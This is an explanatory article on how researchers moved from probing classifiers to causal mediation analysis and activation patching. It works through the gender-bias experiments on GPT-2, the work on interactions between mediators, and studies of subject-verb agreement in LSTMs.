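# Causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions in NLP, and how they led to activation patching

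## What probing can show and why researchers began to intervene

Causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions are methods for finding out how a neural network arrives at its output. Both work by changing numbers inside the network while it runs and measuring the effect on the output. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) introduced them around 2020. The same operation is now called activation patching and is a standard tool for studying large language models. Earlier research on the inside of these networks relied mostly on probing, which reads a network's internal numbers without changing them. Researchers began to intervene largely because they had doubts about what probing results meant.

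### The parts of a language model

A language model assigns every possible next word a probability that depends on the words so far, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) study GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. In one of their examples, GPT-2 assigns "she" a probability of about 22.4% after "The nurse said that", and "he" about 3.1%.

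To compute these probabilities, the network turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each number in a vector is the activation of one neuron. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and each of its layers makes two contributions. Attention heads move information between words: for a given word, a head computes a set of weights that add up to 1, spreads them over that word and the earlier ones, and brings in a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from them. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Neither contribution replaces the existing vector. If h is the vector that enters a layer at some word, a the contribution of the attention heads and m that of the feed-forward network, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the vector that comes out is

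h′ = h + a + m.

These additions are the residual connections. Because of them, something that layer 2 adds to the vector can still be there in layer 20, even if no layer in between has used it.

Much of the early research was on the LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence word by word and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each word to the next. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, makes one pass in each direction.

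### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. To build one for verb tense, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs many sentences through it, records the activation vector h for each, and trains the classifier to predict "past" or "present" from h alone. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences. The simplest kind is a linear probe, softmax(Ah + b), which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and converts the sums into probabilities. Other probes add one or two hidden layers and can detect more complicated patterns.

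*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach back to about 2015, and by 2018 it had a standard form. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) published ten probing tasks, including sentence length, word order, tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, each with 100,000 training sentences. No verb in the tense task appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe could not succeed by remembering individual verbs. If a probe for tense succeeded, they wrote, the network "is storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates" (an embedding is the vector that stands for a word or sentence).

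A successful probe was taken to show that a network's vectors contain certain information. Some researchers went further and, as Belinkov documents, treated it as evidence of how the network performs its own task, especially when the probe was linear. Even the weaker claim needed care. Conneau and colleagues noticed that in 95.2% of their test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence. This helps explain why a probe could predict the main verb's tense very well from a plain average of word vectors, which doesn't identify the main clause.

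A toy example shows why the stronger reading fails. Suppose a network's hidden state has two neurons, one holding a number x and the other a number z, and the output is y = 1·x + 0·z. A linear probe for z will learn to copy the second neuron and be right every time. But the weight from that neuron to the output is zero, so when x = 2 the output is 2 whether z is 5 or 500.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version of the argument that is more worrying, because the unused information looks like part of a sensible calculation. Its example network adds three digits i, j and k. The hidden layer holds the values i + j, i + j + k and k, and the weights from these to the output are 0, 1 and 0. For the input 1, 2, 4, the hidden values are 3, 7 and 4, and the output is 7. Someone who guesses that the network first adds i and j and then adds k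 can probe for i + j and k, find both with perfect accuracy, and wrongly take the guess as confirmed. The network computes the whole sum in one step, and the two probed values don't affect the output because their weights are 0.

### Control tasks and control datasets

Whether real networks behave like this is an empirical matter. Two studies did most to shake confidence in probing, and they raised separate problems.

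Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a high score reflects the network at all, or only the probe's own ability to learn. They worked with ELMo, a language model built from BiLSTMs, and with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe must assign each word one of 45 tags. For comparison they built a control task. Every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it wherever it occurred, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. Since these tags have nothing to do with language, a probe can score well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

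selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Memorisation could therefore account for much of this probe's score on the real tags, although the figures do not prove this. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

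The control also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. Several studies had found that part of speech was easier to predict from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same, with linear probe accuracies of 97.2% and 96.6%, but selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that the first layer makes words easier to identify because it is closer to the original word vectors, and that a word's identity is already a strong clue to its part of speech.

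Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disagreed that memorising should count against a probe. They argued that anyone who wants to know what information a vector contains should use a more powerful probe. This position is consistent, but as Hewitt and Liang had pointed out, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. In that sense the sentence itself also "contains" its parts of speech, so finding that a network's activations contain them is no longer very informative. The dispute mattered less in practice than it seemed to. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared selectivity with the alternative control that Pimentel's group had proposed, using English, French and Spanish data, and found that the two agreed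 closely.

Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, investigated this by training networks on a task for which a given property was useless. The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. From MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it cannot help predict the answer. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on ordinary MultiNLI samples of equal size, then probed all of them for the property in question.

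The table gives the probes' accuracy, in per cent, for a BiLSTM that averages its hidden states. Guessing would yield 50.

| Training data | Initial word vectors | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | Pretrained | 82.93 | 79.53 | 76.11 |
| Property held constant | Pretrained | 82.79 | 78.81 | 75.48 |
| Ordinary sample | Random | 63.75 | 68.50 | 63.89 |
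| Property held constant | Random | 63.07 | 69.12 | 63.77 |

Probing accuracy hardly changed when the network had no reason to represent the property. The lower half of the table points to one source of the information, the word vectors that networks usually start from. These come from earlier training on large amounts of text and already carry a good deal of information about tense and number. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above chance, and it was again about the same whether or not the property could have helped with the task.

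The researchers sorted sentences with an automatic parser, and the resulting tense labels matched those of the original probing benchmark only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. A further experiment with artificial data avoids this problem. The "sentences" were strings of letters, the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Probes detected it less well in networks with smaller hidden states, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the explanation.

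The problem persists in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B, after splitting the model's activations into thousands of separate features. When they removed features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer, up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The researchers had chosen the first group partly for its influence on the answer, so some gap was to be expected. The gap narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9% when they used a smaller set of features and averaged over five runs.

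### What remains of probing

Probes are still useful when researchers only need to know what can be decoded from a network's activations. Ravichander and colleagues themselves give the example of sentence vectors that another system will reuse. The builders of that system need to know what information the vectors contain, however it got there. Belinkov concludes that, with good controls, probes support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another.

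A probe's failure can also be more informative than its success. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) observe in *Amnesic Probing* that if no probe can recover a property, the network has no information about it to use. The failure of a linear probe alone does not rule out that the information is there in a more complicated form. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical and related properties, one at a time, from the activations of BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words. They found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much word prediction suffered without it. Six cases are few for a correlation, but they are enough to show that inferring use from probe accuracy is unsafe.

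Probes do sometimes find information that a network uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust the hidden states of an LSTM, which improved its grammar. They had to change the network's activations to learn that it used what the probe had found.

### Setting a value instead of reading it

Asking whether a network uses a value means asking what would happen if that value were different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for such questions. The conditional probability P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and lets everything that depends on X change accordingly. For example, a storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down by hand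 does not change the probability of a storm.

An intervention on a network is a do-operation of this kind. The researcher sets an input or an activation to a chosen value, overriding the value it would normally have, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. Vig and colleagues intervene on the input when they change "nurse" to "man" in the sentence above. They intervene on activations to separate the direct effect of that change from the indirect effect that passes through a particular neuron or attention head.

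In medicine, questions of this type face what the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that the same patient cannot take drug A and not take it at the same moment. Doctors therefore compare groups of patients and must account for every other way the groups might differ. With a network, as Vig and colleagues point out, researchers can run the same sentence through the same network under every condition and compare the outputs directly. Geiger and colleagues describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which a researcher can observe and alter every quantity. They consider the hard part to be finding, among all those quantities, a pattern simple enough to count as an explanation.

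Inserting an arbitrary value may also put the network into a state that no real input would produce, in which case its output would reveal little about how it normally works. A common solution is to run the network on a second input, called the source, and insert an activation from that run while the network processes the original input, called the base. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because combining one source activation with many base activations can still produce a state that no single input would.

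In the toy network with y = x, suppose the base input gives x = 2 and z = 5, and the source input gives x = 7 and z = 1. Copying z from the source leaves the output at 2, while copying x changes it to 7. The same procedure shows that the guess about the adding network is wrong. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 4 and the source input is 5, 3, 6. If the network added i and j first and then k, inserting the source's value for i + j, which is 8, would change the output to 8 + 4 = 12, but the output stays at 7.

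## Causal mediation analysis and gender bias in GPT-2

In the toy networks above, copying a value from one run to another either changed the output or didn't. In GPT-2, a change to the prompt affects the output through thousands of neurons, so researchers need to measure how much of the effect passes through each one. Epidemiologists had already defined such a measure for medicine, and in 2020 Vig and colleagues applied the idea to language models, with gender bias as their test case.

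### Direct and indirect effects in medicine

People who stop smoking have fewer heart attacks, and some of the benefit may come from lower blood pressure. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) tried to separate the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, such as blood pressure, from the part that does not. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) uses the smoking example to explain this problem. Robins and Greenland's "pure direct effect" of stopping is the change in heart-attack risk if each person stopped smoking but kept the blood pressure they would have had as a smoker. They showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate direct effects, can give biased results. Randomly assigning people to treatment does not solve the problem without further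 assumptions.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adopted this definition, renamed the quantity the natural direct effect and paired it with a natural indirect effect. In his example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. The aspirin may also affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Aspirin is then a mediator, because part of the drug's effect passes through it.

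To find the natural direct effect, one would give patients the drug but hold each patient's aspirin at the amount they take without it. To find the natural indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. Let x mean that a patient gets the drug and x\* that they do not, let Z be their aspirin intake and Y their recovery, and let E stand for the average over patients. Then

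TE = E[Y(x, Z(x))] − E[Y(x\*, Z(x\*))]

NDE = E[Y(x, Z(x\*))] − E[Y(x\*, Z(x\*))]

NIE = E[Y(x\*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x\*, Z(x\*))].

A simpler option would be to give everyone the same dose of aspirin and then compare patients with and without the drug. Pearl calls the difference the controlled direct effect. It would not help a manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug will still work once it no longer causes headaches, because people will keep taking different amounts of aspirin for other reasons. The indirect effect also has no controlled version, since holding the aspirin constant cannot stop the drug from acting directly.

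The fundamental problem of causal inference makes the natural effects hard to measure in people. In a neural network, researchers can record the mediator's value in one run and insert it in a second.

### Neurons and attention heads as mediators

Vig and colleagues replace the drug with a change of wording, the aspirin with a neuron or attention head, and recovery with a measure of gender bias. For a prompt u, the measure is

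y(u) = p(anti-stereotypical word | u) / p(stereotypical word | u).

After "The nurse said that", the stereotypical word is "she" and the anti-stereotypical word is "he". The measure y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". It is below 1 when the stereotypical word is more probable, and an unbiased model would have y = 1. GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y ≈ 0.14. When the researchers change "nurse" to "man", "he" rises to 31.5% and "she" falls to 2.4%, so y ≈ 13.1.

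Now let y(a, b) be the bias measure when the prompt contains the word a and the mediator has the value it would take if the prompt contained the word b. The three effects are

TE = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

NDE = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

NIE = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1.

For this prompt, TE = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. The total effect would be zero if GPT-2 responded to "nurse" exactly as it responds to "man". For a dataset, the researchers compute each effect for every prompt and then take the average. Pearl's formulas subtract one value from the other, but the researchers express the change as a proportion of the original value because y varies widely between prompts.

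The following numbers for a single neuron are invented. Suppose that the neuron's activation is 0.4 at the word "nurse" and −1.1 at the word "man". To measure its NIE, a researcher runs "The man said that" and records the −1.1. The researcher then runs "The nurse said that", replaces the 0.4 with −1.1 and lets the later layers compute as usual. Here the "nurse" sentence is the base input and the "man" sentence is the source input. If "he" now gets 3.4% and "she" 22.1%, y is 0.154 and

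NIE = 0.154/0.14 − 1 = 0.10.

For the NDE, base and source swap roles. The researcher runs "The man said that" and holds the neuron at 0.4. If y is 12.6, the NDE is 12.6/0.14 − 1 = 89. Almost all of the total effect would then bypass this neuron, as one would expect of one neuron among thousands.

### Prompts and total effects

Vig and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2, from a compressed version with 82 million parameters to one with 1,558 million. To study neurons, they put 169 professions into 17 templates, such as "The … said that" and "The … cried because", making 2,873 prompts. They replaced each profession with the gender opposite to its stereotype, so "nurse" became "man" and "doctor" became "woman", and intervened on neurons only at that word.

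The researchers studied attention heads with prompts from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets that test whether a system relies on stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. One Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A likely continuation is "was caring" if "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The measure y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the intervention changes "she" to "he". The mediator is a head's set of attention weights. The researchers used 160 prompts from the Winobias development set, 130 from its test set, and 44 from Winogender.

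For most of their results on these two datasets, they removed every prompt with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of those with a positive effect. This left 87 of the 160 development prompts for GPT-2 small. The table shows how much this selection affects the results. It also gives the effect of replacing all neurons at once and the sum of the effects of replacing them one at a time.

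| GPT-2 version | Parameters (millions) | Professions: all neurons at once | Professions: sum of single-neuron effects | Winobias: total effect, selected prompts | Winobias: total effect, all 160 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 82 | 130.9 | 6.8 | 0.118 | 0.012 |
| Small | 117 | 112.3 | 4.0 | 0.249 | 0.115 |
| Medium | 345 | 116.0 | 3.5 | 0.774 | 0.474 |
| Large | 774 | 96.9 | 2.1 | 0.751 | 0.427 |
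| XL | 1,558 | 225.2 | 2.9 | 1.049 | 0.660 |

Selection more than doubles the effect in GPT-2 small and multiplies it by ten in the distilled version. The ranking of the models stays the same, and on WinoBias larger models generally show larger effects. On the profession prompts, the effect shows no steady trend with model size, although the largest model has by far the largest effect.

As a control, the researchers ran GPT-2 small with random weights. The total effect on the profession prompts was 0.12, compared with 112.3 for the trained model, so GPT-2's response to these words came from training. The difference was smaller on Winobias, where the total effect was 0.07 with random weights and 0.25 with trained ones.

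They also compared the total effects with ratings of how strongly people associate each profession with one gender. The ratings correlated with the logarithm of the total effect at 0.35 to 0.45, depending on the model. On the two pronoun datasets, where they compared the effects with employment statistics, the correlation was only 0.17 to 0.26.

### How few components are enough

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. When Vig and colleagues inserted the attention weights of each head separately, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. They then built a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that most increased the group's joint effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144, and the first six added came from layers 4 and 5. The random network showed no such pattern.

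Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so ten heads can match the total partly because the contributions of the others cancel out.

Some of the leading heads have recognisable roles. In the nurse and farmer sentence, head 10 of layer 5 attends from the pronoun to the person the stereotype suggests, head 8 of layer 5 attends to the words after that person, and head 6 of layer 4 attends to the other person. In 2019, Jesse Vig had already linked head 10 of layer 5 to pronouns by looking at its attention patterns. The interventions add evidence that the model's predictions depend on where these heads attend.

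The results for neurons were similar, in that replacing about 4% of them in GPT-2 small matched the effect of replacing all of them. Of that group, 57% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Replacing every neuron at the profession word must produce the total effect, because it is equivalent to changing the word. Replacing only the word's embedding must do the same, because the two prompts differ in nothing else. An embedding in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, about 8% of the neurons that the researchers counted, so a small share of neurons had to be enough. The experiment also showed that half as many are enough, and that many of these are in later layers.

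### When direct and indirect effects do not add up

It seems natural that the direct and indirect effects should add up to the total effect, but in general they do not. Writing out the three formulas and subtracting gives

TE − NDE − NIE = [y(man, man) − y(man, nurse) − y(nurse, man) + y(nurse, nurse)] / y(nurse, nurse).

The right-hand side is the interaction between the mediator and the rest of the network. It is zero if

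y(man, man) − y(man, nurse) = y(nurse, man) − y(nurse, nurse).

This is the no-interaction condition, which means that changing the mediator changes y by the same amount whichever word is in the prompt. The invented neuron does not satisfy it, because changing its activation raises y by 0.5 in the "man" sentence (from 12.6 to 13.1) but by only 0.014 in the "nurse" sentence. The interaction is (0.5 − 0.014)/0.14 ≈ 3.5, which is the part of the total effect that remains after subtracting the NDE of 89 and the NIE of 0.1.

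In a more extreme example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero. The drug still cures the patient, so the total effect comes entirely from the interaction between the drug and aspirin.

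Pearl proved that the total effect of going from x\* to x always equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from x to x\*. In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so TE = NIE + NDE. Transformers are not linear, so Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects for attention heads on Winobias nearly added up to the total effect. They tested the no-interaction condition for every head and every Winobias example by plotting one side of the equation against the other. A perfect match would give a slope of 1. The slope was 1.04 (R² = 0.78), so the condition held fairly well on average but not in every case.

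Mediators can also interact. The sum of all heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model, so the researchers concluded that heads work largely independently. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all neurons added up to 4.0, but their joint effect was 112.3. The researchers concluded that neurons act "synergistically", each adding to the effects of others.

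Some of this difference may come from how they measured bias. GPT-2 computes a score for every word and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so y = exp(score of "he" − score of "she"). If several neurons each add to the score difference, their effects on y multiply. Suppose ten neurons each multiply y by 1.5. Each has an NIE of 0.5, so their NIEs sum to 5. Together they multiply y by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, for a joint effect of 56.7, even though their contributions to the score difference only add.

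If many small effects sum to 4.0 but combine by multiplying, their joint effect is roughly e⁴ − 1 ≈ 54, about half the effect observed in GPT-2 small. The same calculation for the distilled model gives about 900, far more than the actual 130.9, so multiplication cannot be the whole explanation. Still, the possibility that effects multiply is a reason for caution when comparing heads with neurons. The total effects on Winobias are small, and small effects give nearly the same result whether they add or multiply. For example, two heads that each raise y by 10% raise it by 21% together if their effects multiply, rather than 20%.

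### What interactions do to rankings of components

Researchers often use indirect effects to rank components and then study the highest-ranked ones. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, argue that interactions can make such rankings misleading. They start from the fact that there are two ways to measure a component's indirect effect. Given an original prompt a and an altered prompt b, researchers can run the original prompt and insert the component's activation from the altered one, which removes the component's normal contribution. Or they can run the altered prompt and restore the component's activation from the original. If Y(a, b) is the output measure for prompt a with the component's activation from prompt b, then

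effect of removal = Y(a, a) − Y(a, b)

effect of restoration = Y(b, a) − Y(b, b).

Removal and restoration differ by Y(a, a) − Y(a, b) − Y(b, a) + Y(b, b), which is the interaction again, without the division. They therefore give the same result only if there is no interaction.

Papers use different names for these quantities. If the altered prompt is the starting point, the effect of restoration is the natural indirect effect (NIE) as Pearl and Vig's group define it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the "pure indirect effect" and use "natural indirect effect" for the effect of removal. Both usages come from the statistical literature, where *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes a "pure" from a "total" natural indirect effect.

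Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because of its residual connections. Whatever a component adds to a vector joins information that has bypassed it, and the later layers process the two together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction is at most

‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C,

where δ_M is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, δ_B is how far it moves the information that bypasses the component, and C is the greatest curvature of the later computation, meaning how far it departs from a straight line. The interaction is zero if any of the three is zero. This gives another reason why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction for heads. Changing "she" to "he" is a small change, so both distances are probably small.

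To test how much the choice between removal and restoration matters, the researchers ranked all attention heads both ways and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 for a subject–verb agreement task whose two prompts differ by one word. On Vig and colleagues' gender-bias task it was 0.603, so even there the ranking depends a good deal on that choice. The lowest values came from larger models and from prompts that differed more, down to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

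The value of 0.15 comes from a task called indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that has occurred only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found a set of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that perform this task, partly by disabling heads in groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could therefore compare their rankings with this set. Their altered prompts contained no repeated name.

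One of the 26, head 9 of layer 9, helps copy the right name to the output. Restoring it in the altered prompt raised the score of the right name relative to the wrong one by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing it from the original prompt lowered the score by only 0.294, because of an interaction of −2.281, and it ranked twelfth on that measure. Four backup heads that behave similarly fell from ranks 4–12 when restored to ranks 15–128 when removed.

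Restoration underrates a different set of heads. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name ranked between 2nd and 26th by removal, but between 19th and 139th by restoration. Restoring one of them has little effect in a prompt without a repeated name, because the heads that would use its output are not active. A researcher who reports only one measure will therefore miss some of the heads that matter.

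Rankings of single components also don't predict the effects of groups. Removing the 26 heads lowered the score difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the score difference by 1.44 when the 26 were in place, but lowered it by 1.08 once the 26 were gone. The gap between 4.0 and 112.3 for neurons in GPT-2 small is another example.

Measuring every possible interaction is impractical. A NeurIPS reviewer (2020) of Vig and colleagues' work pointed out how much computation it would take to test even pairs of neurons, and GPT-2 small has about 50 million such pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring each component's interaction with the rest of the network, which takes only the four runs in the formula. A large interaction is a warning that the component's importance depends on what the other components are doing, although it doesn't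 show which ones.

### Dependence on the measure, the prompts and the model

A proportional measure gives great weight to prompts for which y starts close to zero. Suppose two professions both reach y = 13 after the change of word, but one starts at 0.5 and the other at 0.01. Their total effects are 25 and 1,299, so the second profession accounts for 98% of the sum. In the nurse example, rounding a starting y of 0.138 to 0.14 would lower the total effect from about 94 to 92.6. The average total effect for GPT-2 small, 112.3, combines an average of 129.4 for stereotypically female professions with one of 15.2 for stereotypically male ones, and therefore does not describe a typical profession.

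The templates also add variation. When Vig and colleagues put the word "woman" into all 17, "she" was 2.5 times as likely as "he" in one template and 45.1 times as likely in another. The person's gender was equally explicit in both, so the difference must come from the rest of the wording.

The researchers checked their results with three other measures. The first scales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1 and then subtracts. The second uses the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities before and after the intervention, and the third is total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions. A minority of heads and neurons still stood out, although less sharply, and larger models still tended to show larger effects on Winobias. The size of that trend depends heavily on the measure. The total effect in GPT-2 XL is about 9 times that in the distilled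 model on the original measure, but only about 4 times on the logarithmic one. On Winogender, total variation rises only from 0.341 for the smallest model to 0.364 for the largest.

The prompts cover only a small part of gender bias. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the study used short openings and varied only the nouns, although verbs such as "cry" can carry stereotypes too. The reviewer also doubted that bias would still be concentrated in a few components for more complex sentences. Another reviewer asked how the method would work when there is no obvious pair of values to swap, for instance if a neuron encoded one of 20 topics. This limits mediation analysis in general, since each effect it measures is specific to one change of input.

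The study also treats gender as binary. Vig and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the shorter version they presented at NeurIPS, and add that results from English may not apply to other languages. They did run one test with a neutral pronoun, changing the profession to "person" and measuring the probability of "they". The effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 in four versions of GPT-2, and more evenly spread over the layers. In GPT-2 small, only about 30 of the 100 neurons with the largest effects were in the word embeddings or the first layer. These results are hard to interpret because the model may have predicted "they" as a plural.

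Most of the findings come from GPT-2. Vig and colleagues found the same concentration in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, which can also predict text from left to right. Results for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa were mixed. These masked models fill in missing words using the context on both sides, so there is no single obvious way to compute the probability of a continuation such as "was caring", and the researchers tried six methods. In the larger version of BERT, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one method and spread out under another, and the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.303 to 0.950.

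They reported that larger versions of the same model had larger total effects in all the families they tested, but their figures include exceptions. On the profession prompts, for example, the total effect was 29.6 for the smaller version of RoBERTa and 1.8 for the larger one. They suspected the scoring methods caused the mixed results for attention heads, but they had no explanation for why neurons in the other models did not follow GPT-2's pattern, in which the effects are strongest in the word embeddings and then drop quickly. Other researchers later applied mediation analysis to subject–verb agreement, where grammar determines which answer is right.

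## Three interventions on subject–verb agreement

An English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, so the correct continuation of "The key to the cabinets" is "is". A model that relied on the nearest noun would predict "are". Here "cabinets" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. In 2016, Tal Linzen and colleagues made agreement a standard test for language models. A model gets a sentence right if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. To do this regularly, it must encode the subject's number, preserve it through the words in between, and use it to predict the verb.

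Between 2018 and 2021, researchers intervened on this behaviour in three ways. In the example above, they could shift the network's state at "key" in the direction that a probe associates with singular subjects, hold one unit at zero for the whole sentence, or set a neuron to the activation it has in "The keys to the cabinets".

### Nudging an LSTM along a probe's gradient

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM trained by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues, with two layers of 650 units each. At each word, each layer updates a hidden state h and a memory cell c, which can hold information over longer stretches. The researchers trained probes to predict from these vectors whether the main verb would be singular or plural. Probes on the second layer's memory cell averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the LSTM favoured the correct verb and 65% where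 it did not. Accuracy already differed between the two groups at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, so the researchers intervened there.

They ran the LSTM up to the subject and stopped it. They then applied four probes, one for h and one for c in each layer, and measured each probe's error E against the correct number. Finally, they moved the activations a little way in the direction that reduces this error:

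h′ = h − η · ∂E/∂h

c′ = c − η · ∂E/∂c

with η = 0.5. The LSTM processed the rest of the sentence from the new state. For a logistic probe with the usual cross-entropy error, the gradient ∂E/∂h is (p − t)w, where w is the probe's weight vector, p is the probability it gives to "plural", and t is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. If such a probe wrongly gave "plural" a probability of 0.7 after "key", the update would subtract 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 times w from h.

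The test set had 41 real sentences and 369 nonsense versions of them, made by replacing the original words with random ones of the same grammatical type. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the real sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The percentage gain was larger on the real sentences, but it came from only about 3 more correct answers, compared with about 18 on the nonsense ones.

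One of the corrected sentences begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Without the intervention, the log-probabilities were −5.75 for "suggests" and −5.70 for "suggest", so the LSTM slightly favoured the wrong form. With the intervention, they were −5.69 and −6.44. The probabilities of the words in between barely changed.

The update uses the correct answer, so the LSTM did not become better at grammar by itself. But the direction the probe found does affect the verb several words later. The experiment does not show which units carry grammatical number, or whether the LSTM also stores it in other ways. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues later developed another probe-guided intervention, AlterRep, to study relative clauses.

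### Ablating one unit at a time

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set each of the same LSTM's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured agreement accuracy on artificial sentences, with 600 for each combination of sentence structure and grammatical number. Two units in the second layer stood out. Zeroing unit 776 lowered accuracy only when the subject was plural, and zeroing unit 988 lowered it only when the subject was singular.

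The table gives accuracy in per cent. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Words between subject and verb | Subject | Noun in between | Intact LSTM | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("the boy greets") | Singular or plural | None | 100 | – | – |
| "openly and deliberately" | Singular | None | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| "openly and deliberately" | Plural | None | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
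| "near the car(s)" | Singular | Plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "near the car(s)" | Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "near the car(s)" | Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| "near the car(s) kindly" | Singular | Plural | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| "near the car(s) kindly" | Plural | Singular | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

In a sentence that begins "The key to the cabinets", a plural noun comes between the singular subject and its verb. Removing one of the model's 1,300 units reduced accuracy on such sentences almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

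The way an LSTM updates its memory explains how one unit can preserve the number. The value of a unit's memory cell at word t is

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ,

where c̃ₜ is a candidate for the new value, and the forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that unit 988 holds −1 after "key". If f = 1 and i = 0 at "cabinets", it still holds −1 afterwards. If f = 0 and i = 1, the candidate computed at "cabinets" replaces it. When Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates of both units, they found roughly the first pattern between subject and verb.

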